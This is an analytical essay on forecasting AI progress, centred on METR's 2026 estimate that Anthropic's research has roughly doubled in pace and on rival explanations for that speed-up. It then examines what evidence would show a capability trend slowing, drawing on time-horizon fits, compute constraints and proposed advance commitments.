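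A prominent threshold forecast comes due within months. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* explains why Greenblatt was sceptical. Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" includes matching or exceeding Nobel prize winners in most disciplines. No benchmark defines that level, so even after the date passes, people may disagree about whether the forecast came true.

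## Has AI progress sped up, and can a speed-up be extrapolated?

Clock speeds and airliner speeds fell below their old trends. Progress can also rise above its old trend, and in November 2026 several forecasters concluded that AI progress had done so. METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Within a week, *AI 2027* had moved its forecast for AI that can replace human researchers into 2027.

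### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the year since October 2025 with the 19 months before it.

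The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the slope of the scores in the two periods and got several answers:

| Estimate | Current rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
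| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

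### Cotra's chain from 2 to 10

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra argues that doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

1. Ability is rising twice as fast because of AI. This takes METR's central estimate at face value and treats a point on AECI as a fixed multiple of effective compute.
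2. Better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so methods have to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute.
3. Researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that their contributions multiply. If experiments don't speed up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in results.
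4. By now the figure is probably about ten. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Steps 2 and 3 are simple enough to calculate. If *s* is the share of past growth in effective compute that came from better methods, and *w* is the weight of labour in research, then:

speed-up in methods = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1)/*s*
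labour uplift = (speed-up in methods)^(1/*w*)

With *s* at one half, METR's range leads to these values:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Labour uplift, *w* = 2/3 | *w* = 1/2 | *w* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 125 |

The result is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Even with Cotra's equal weights, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 2.6 to 25, and the figure for all developers, 1.4, gives an uplift of about 3. The chain supports the conclusion that labour has sped up by more than progress has, because this holds in every row. It doesn't establish that the uplift is ten, and the last step, from "four to nine" to ten, is a judgement.

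Cotra notes that ten is close to the figure of about twelve that Anthropic's staff report informally. The calculation's flexibility makes this match less impressive. A tenfold uplift is also an extraordinary claim, because it means each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days for every calendar day, including time for reading and meetings. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined uplift the same way and called even a factor of four very unlikely at that time.

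Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up the researchers who build the next AI. Extrapolating this feedback naively gives superintelligence within a year.

### Sooner, or faster and faster

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes two conclusions that could follow from METR's report. The first is that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, which he calls an intelligence explosion. Davidson, whose earlier model of AI takeoff included a feedback loop from automation, considers METR's report strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second.

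The second depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself without more compute. Suppose a gain of 10 points on a capability index leads to enough extra research to add 8 more, which then lead to another 6.4, and so on. The total gain approaches 50 points. If the first 10 points lead to 12 more instead, and the ratio holds, each round is larger than the last. An observer who saw only the first round would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

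Davidson divides the loop into three stages and asks what METR's report adds about each:

- More capable AI provides more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a very large increase in labour.
- More labour provides more research effort overall. The evidence here changes his mind only slightly. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless on its own. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
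- More research effort provides more capable AI. This also looks a little stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than before.

Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up needs another explanation, and Davidson argues that this usually means accepting a stronger third stage, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew much faster. He still thinks the loop "could go either way". In the first version of his post, he estimated that fully automated research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

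### The forecasters' November revision

The AI Futures Project had published its previous forecasts less than three months earlier. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive version, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The forecasters responded by moving their dates. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. By 10 November, all the forecasters expected one in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

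They supported the revision with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the August model:

| What they extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
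| A simple feedback model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of their uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The August model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but most of the methods depend on Anthropic's data. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or its index exaggerates recent gains, several of the dates would all shift in the same direction. Davidson's model also assumes the self-sustaining loop, which he considers uncertain.

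The filtered model has a different weakness. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the world may have taken an unlikely path, the model may be wrong, or the measurement may be too high. Filtering assumes that the world took an unlikely path. But if the 4% was right, and METR would report a speed-up of this size 80% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it had not, the chance that it really happened would be only 25%. Lifland and colleagues have good reason to doubt their August model's 4%. They looked for what the model got wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so the filtered version is a weak guide to February 2027.

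### One bend and several lines

Over one year, a single jump can look like a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much better than the models before it, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have used more compute than the company's trend would imply. If so, later models could improve more slowly. Eight months of progress in two is a gain of six months, which would raise the average rate over an otherwise normal year to 1.5 times the old rate. The following year's rate would be normal again.

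The public models fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old slope, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models keep rising too fast for that. A jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the scores quite well. Assuming that Mythos took ten weeks to affect the research raises that figure to 1.69. These fits are based on a handful of points with wide error bars, and two of the points for unreleased models appear to be other versions of models already on the graph.

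The timing is also consistent with an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up AI research. Across the industry, scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. In a comment posted after METR's report on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the writer asks why the second break shouldn't be the same effect of reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with the first break, because they weren't yet good enough. This explanation fits the rise in the industry's top score in 2026, which was roughly as fast as Cotra had forecast in January. It also partly fits METR's own view of late 2025, though METR believes that AI has since become the main cause.

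OpenAI's models also show a break in trend. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code, measured before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ratio may be so large because earlier progress was unusually slow. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that was already available. Those would be one-time gains. METR likewise lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate for Anthropic could be too high.

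Other data from OpenAI are mixed. Its researchers' use of coding agents has risen about tenfold since July, and they change far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because computing power may limit how many experiments a lab can run. Better AI would then improve the choice of experiments, as Cotra's third step assumes, without increasing their number.

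These explanations matter little for the past year but a great deal for the next. By dprkay's reading, AECI is rising by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. Epoch AI's early rule of thumb equated five points on its index with one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the rule also applies to AECI, a year's growth would be:

| Pace over the next year | AECI points | Growth in time horizon |
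|---|---|---|
| Returns to the earlier rate | 15 | 8-fold |
| Stays at the current rate | 29 | 56-fold |
| Doubles again | 58 | 3,100-fold |

The middle row implies that horizons double about every two months, whereas METR's November plot, which covers models from several companies, showed them doubling every 3.6 months. Either Anthropic's unreleased models are improving faster than the rest, or the rule no longer holds.

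The last row depends on the speed-up itself continuing, but the data contain only one change of slope. Forecasters would need several such changes to fit a rate of acceleration. The 1960 formula for world population was fitted to centuries of accelerating growth and still failed within a decade.

### Taking the insiders' word

Simon's audience in 1957 had to trust his sense of how fast research was moving. METR's readers are better informed because they have a graph of scores, an interval and a list of the kinds of evidence that Anthropic withheld. But they still have to rely mostly on METR's judgement about what caused the speed-up. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Anthropic said it withheld the information because releasing it could help other developers move faster.

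METR is an outside organisation and took no payment, but it depended on Anthropic for access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed both facts, and also that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

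Insiders' estimates call for more caution. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey on AI's usefulness provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answers were coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic's published wording could also differ from its private view. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

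Yet if METR's figure is right, the outsiders' forecasts were further off than the insiders' impressions. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while people at the labs had been warning of faster progress for months. But the evidence for METR's figure also comes mostly from inside the company, so it can't settle how far to trust insiders next time.

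AI companies have begun to publish their loss curves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's on 4 December, in response to OpenAI's. Outsiders can now compare the two, but loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent improvement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss before that stage, but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while Epoch AI's index and a similar one by METR did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

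## What evidence would show that an AI trend is ending?

If AI progress slowed down today, forecasters would probably need most of a year to show it. Suppose time horizons have been doubling every 4 months and the doubling time slips to 8. After *t* months, the old trend has grown by a factor of 2^(t/4) and the real horizon by only 2^(t/8), so the horizon falls short of the trend by a factor of:

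2^(t/4) ÷ 2^(t/8) = 2^(t/8)

The shortfall is a factor of 1.4 after 4 months and 2 after 8. If the estimate for a single model could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, a result below the trend is weak evidence until the shortfall exceeds that, which takes about 10 months. Starting from 40 hours, the old trend would by then have reached 226 hours and the real horizon 95 hours.

Errors that differ from model to model cause this delay because they hide a slowdown. Cotra's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, a factor of 2.3 below the central estimate of 12. ErnestScribbler also found a factor of 2.3 for errors in the human times, but those errors affect all models equally, so they move the whole line up or down and don't cause the delay.

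### More models and longer tasks

Testing more models would reveal a slowdown sooner. If a new model came out every month, each with an independent error of up to 2.3, a line fitted to the shortfalls would show the slowdown after about 7 months. With four models a month, it would take about 4 months. But these figures assume that forecasters know the old doubling time exactly, and METR's January interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days. The errors also aren't fully independent, because all models attempt the same tasks and a few odd ones among the longest can affect every new model.

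Forecasters also have to wait for METR to publish. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. If growth had slowed in June, the public series would have had no new point to show it until November.

When models reach a test's ceiling, it takes longer to tell whether a trend is ending, because on an ordinary benchmark the ceiling looks like a plateau in ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so models can't score much higher however good they become.

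Near the ceiling of METR's measure, confidence intervals widen, mostly upwards, rather than scores bunching together. This happens because the suite has too few tasks that the model fails. It makes a slowdown harder to detect, since a model has clearly fallen behind the old trend only if the trend lies above the top of the model's interval. For Opus 4.6 the top was 66 hours, 5.5 times the central estimate. If the doubling time rose from 4 months to 8, the slowdown would take almost 20 months to show up in a single model with an interval that wide.

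Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. Longer tasks would fix this, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which makes a slowdown easier to detect in 2027 than it was in spring 2026.

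### The sigmoid of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data already fitted a plateau as well as an exponential. They took the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁ × date + δ₂)))

Here γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how steep the curve is, and δ₂ sets when it rises. The fitted curve's turning point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the month before, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the fitted ceiling must have been roughly three to four hours.

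METR had fitted a sigmoid to its own data and found a turning point far in the future. The two results differ partly because the fits measure error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. Their sigmoid had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Five minutes is a small error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 2 hours 42 minutes, but it is more than 150 times GPT-2's horizon of two seconds. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last year or so of data, in which the points happened to lie close to a straight line.

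Ge and colleagues also proposed a second forecasting model, which included a mechanism for progress. It treated an AI model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers train on top of it, and gave each its own sigmoid. The base curve reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecasts were similar to those from METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, after which METR's kept climbing and theirs levelled off.

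Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several sigmoids, with turning points spaced evenly in time, can look exponential for a long time before flattening. In the simplified version behind the proof, each technology adds the same amount to the growth rate until it levels off, after which it adds nothing. With four technologies, the growth rate would fall to three quarters of its initial value, then half, then a quarter, then zero. Steady exponential growth therefore requires new breakthroughs to replace the old ones, and Ge and colleagues saw no guarantee that these would keep coming.

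METR has responded to such curves in general, without naming the paper, by arguing that early data cannot determine the ceiling. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling has slowed only slightly, and the 95% interval around METR's original doubling time was wide enough to include that slowing. The data of early 2025 were therefore consistent with a ceiling ten times the horizon at that time and also with no ceiling.

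Measurements outside the paper's data went against the plateau. In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was above the simple sigmoid's implied ceiling, but the paper did not include it among its 15 models. Two weeks after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of its interval was above the ceiling. By November 2026, the two-part model's forecast was below METR's long-run line, which itself gave only about 7 hours, while the best models were finishing tasks of about 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, but changing the tasks had altered earlier estimates by half, which is too little to explain a sixfold gap.

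Ge and colleagues had said that they only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish their own, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their point about fragility still holds. A believer in the two-part model could add a third sigmoid for whatever drove progress in 2026 and expect that one to level off next. But a forecaster who can always add another curve never has to admit a mistake, so only the version with dates is worth testing, and that version failed.

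### Horizons that follow compute

Another way to predict a slowdown is to look at what feeds the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that if compute grows more slowly, time horizons will too, and in the same proportion. They start from two equations:

horizon = F(*A* × *C*)
yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

- *C* is training compute, and *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. F can be any smooth function.
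- *E* is the compute that a lab spends on experiments.
- λ sets how much faster research goes with more experiments, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

The second equation has a useful property. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms soon settle into growing at λ/β times that rate. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) times the rate of compute, as long as training and experiments keep the same shares of the total. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, F must turn a given percentage rise in effective compute into the same percentage rise in the horizon every time. This leaves:

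horizon growth = *e* × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

where *e* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *e* at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 for OpenAI. One per cent more compute therefore lengthens the horizon by about 0.45% directly and by another 0.43% through better algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of horizons, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

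They checked the constant *e* on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line. One slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text. They don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the line flattened slightly at the top.

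The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast is that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the simple trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

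The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period. If growth dropped to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by two years, and one due at the start of 2031 would slip by six. In a version where *e* shrinks as compute grows, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

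### Chips, money, power and permits

The compute assumption has not failed so far, but it has barely been tested, because the projected slowdown is more than a year away. Epoch AI estimated in November that training compute was still growing fivefold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown more than fourfold a year since 2023, judging by its latest quarter.

Chips may be the first limit. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A lab whose training compute grows fivefold in the same time has to nearly double its share of the total annually, and if it began with a tenth, it would have everything within four years. After that it could grow only as fast as the total. If capital dried up instead and spending stayed flat, compute would still grow by about 49% a year as chips got cheaper. Starting from a doubling time of four months, the proportional rule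 gives:

| Limit on compute | Growth per year | Doubling time of horizons | Months until horizons are 2.3 times below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 4 months | – |
| Labs grow only with total capacity | 2.6-fold | 6.7 months | 12 |
| Spending stops rising | 1.5-fold | 16 months | 6 |

Electricity and building permits affect compute after a delay. Whitfill and colleagues cite an analysis in which Epoch AI expected compute growth to slow because of increasing lead times. Power shortages and towns' refusals to allow data centres lengthen those lead times further. A refusal doesn't affect existing models, but it reduces the compute available in the year the data centre would have opened, unless the developer builds elsewhere. A run of refusals is therefore an early but uncertain sign of a slowdown.

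The proportional rule itself has done less well. Under this rule, cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 would require compute to double almost twice as often, growing about fifteenfold a year instead of fourfold. The compute data show no such increase. Horizons must have sped up for another reason, probably because reinforcement learning got more out of the same compute.

Faster growth also shortens the predicted delay, because milestones can now arrive before the slowdown. In May, METR's longest 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. One month of work, or 167 hours, is 5.8 doublings away. If each doubling continues to take 3.6 months, the horizon would reach one month in early 2028, at about the time Whitfill and colleagues predict the slowdown will begin. They predicted that the slowdown would delay this milestone by seven years.

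The rule depends most on the assumption that labs run short of compute for experiments but never of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster without more chips. There was evidence against this assumption from Anthropic in November. METR attributed most of the current speed-up there to AI's help with research and, according to Mowshowitz, found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

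In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the second equation, and halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to offset the slowdown. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, and no lab could hire fast enough to reach 6.7-fold. Cotra thinks AI may already make each Anthropic researcher about ten times as productive, which would offset the slowdown for a little over a year. After that, the multiplier would have to keep growing just as quickly.

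### Two false alarms

In late 2024, news reports said that AI had hit a "scaling wall" because the newest large models had improved less than their developers had hoped. Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers believed abilities were levelling off. But in December 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had a time horizon of 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's. Four months later, o3 had a time horizon more than twice as long as o1's.

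The reports were partly right. Returns from pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, weakened for a time, at least at OpenAI, where the loss on the company's own code barely fell until February 2026. The mistake was to treat one stage of training as the whole of AI progress. Someone who watched only clock speeds in 2005 would similarly have thought that computers had stopped improving.

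The second alarm followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap, but METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, only modestly above the 1 hour 32 minutes it then gave for o3. The two models were released 113 days apart, so the increase implies a doubling time of 197 days, slightly faster than the long-run trend. GPT-5 looked slow only to people who expected a doubling every four months, and it fell short of that trend by a factor of just 1.3. A single model could not have shown a slowdown so soon.

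The 80% horizon looked worse. It had risen from 20 minutes to 25, a pace that would double it in almost a year. In the discussion of tdo's post, one reader called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, whose graph showed about four hours for the end of 2025. That was fair, since the curve did prove too fast, but the result didn't show that progress was slowing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calculated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, down from 185 days in 2024 and about 210 before that. Three months after GPT-5, Opus 4.5 had more than twice GPT-5's horizon.

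Two mistaken predictions that an AI trend was ending don't make the next one less likely to be right. The trends in world population and airliner speeds also continued for decades despite sceptics' doubts before they ended.

### A slowdown on purpose

Developers or governments might also slow AI down deliberately. Nguyen and Fithian report that this idea was front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026, and that METR's plot had earlier helped persuade people to call for a slowdown. A measured trend could therefore help bring about its own end, as the energy forecasts of the 1970s may have done.

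On a graph of time horizons against release dates, a deliberate slowdown looks the same as one caused by technical limits. It can also be hard to detect. If every developer waited six weeks once, horizons would stay below the old trend by a factor of about 1.3, and measurement error would hide the difference. If they added six weeks to every four-month doubling, the doubling time would rise to 5.4 months, and it would take about 19 months for a single model's result to show the change.

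The best way to tell the two apart is to plot ability against effective compute instead of dates. If developers hold back, each tenfold increase in effective compute should still bring the usual gain, and only the timing of those increases should change. If the technology is reaching its limits, each increase should bring a smaller gain. Outsiders would need to know how much compute a lab used and how good its unreleased models were, since a lab could also keep training at full speed and publish less. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show how hard this information is to get.

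Forecasts that assume labs go as fast as they can, like those of the AI Futures Project, would be neither right nor wrong after a deliberate slowdown. That is reasonable if the slowdown is public and somebody can date it. Otherwise forecasters could cite a slowdown to excuse any miss.

### Signs at four levels

Evidence about a trend can come from the resources going in, from the gain that each unit of resources brings, from tests of the finished models, and from their use at work. The times in this table are rough and assume a slowdown about as large as the one from 4 months to 8:

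| Level | What forecasters would observe | Time needed | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute or spending grows half as fast at several leading labs | Two to four quarters of accounts | Labs move compute from training to running models, or slow down on purpose |
| Return on inputs | Ten times the effective compute brings a smaller gain than before | One or two generations of models | One lab's mistakes, or gains from a stage of training that the measure leaves out |
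| Test results | New models from several developers fall below the old trend | 4 to 10 months, or up to 20 near a test's ceiling | Test saturation, unreleased models, or a deliberate slowdown |
| Use at work | Agents' success rate on a fixed mix of real tasks stops rising | 3 to 6 months | Staff hand over harder tasks, or the remaining tasks are impossible |

Changes in inputs are the earliest sign of a slowdown, but only if a lack of resources causes it. Tracking inputs would not have revealed that clock speeds were about to stop rising, because the chip industry was still growing when they did.

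Agents' success rate on real work may show that a trend is ending sooner than a time horizon would. According to OpenAI figures reported by EconoTimes, their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about three percentage points a month between March and October. If it stalled, it would be ten points below that trend within three months. However, OpenAI warns that people may change what they delegate, which would make the rate harder to interpret. Staff could avoid most of this problem by giving each new model the same set of real tasks, provided the tasks stay out of the training data.

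No single level of evidence is conclusive, but some combinations leave few plausible explanations. If compute keeps growing and models from several developers still fall behind the trend on a test with plenty of unsolved tasks, neither saturation nor a shortage of resources explains the slowdown, and lower returns become the most likely cause. If scores on an old test flatten while agents take over more real work, the test is probably saturated. Naam argues that the reverse is happening now, with test scores rising quickly while performance on real work improves slowly. If that continues, the test trend could last for years after it has stopped being very informative about jobs.

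A change of scale can also look like a slowdown. On Nguyen and Fithian's corrected scale, a model whose ability rises steadily moves quickly from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then takes much longer for each further doubling. Anyone who switched to that scale without replotting the old points would see a bend caused by the conversion.

### Commitments in advance

Few forecasters have said in advance what result would convince them that a trend had ended. Ge and colleagues came close, because their two-part model gave a date after which its forecast had to diverge from METR's trend line. Whitfill and colleagues committed to a rule instead of a date, and published a web tool that calculates time horizons from any compute path a user enters. Cotra's January forecast gave a 20% chance that the time horizon would be less than 15 hours at the end of 2026. A result that low would have been a mild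 surprise, but she did not say what she would conclude from it.

The clearest commitment is the definition of "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026. As Cotra explains it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's work must be a plausible cause. Because the definition specifies what to measure, how large the change must be and a rival explanation to rule out, Cotra could conclude from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

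A forecaster could write the same kind of rule for a slowdown. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would lead to about 400 hours a year later, and doubling at half that pace would lead to about 127. A forecaster might promise to give up the current trend if no developer's best model passes 130 hours by November 2027. The forecaster would need to require a suite with enough tasks well over 130 hours long, and to name in advance the public announcements that would count as a deliberate slowdown.
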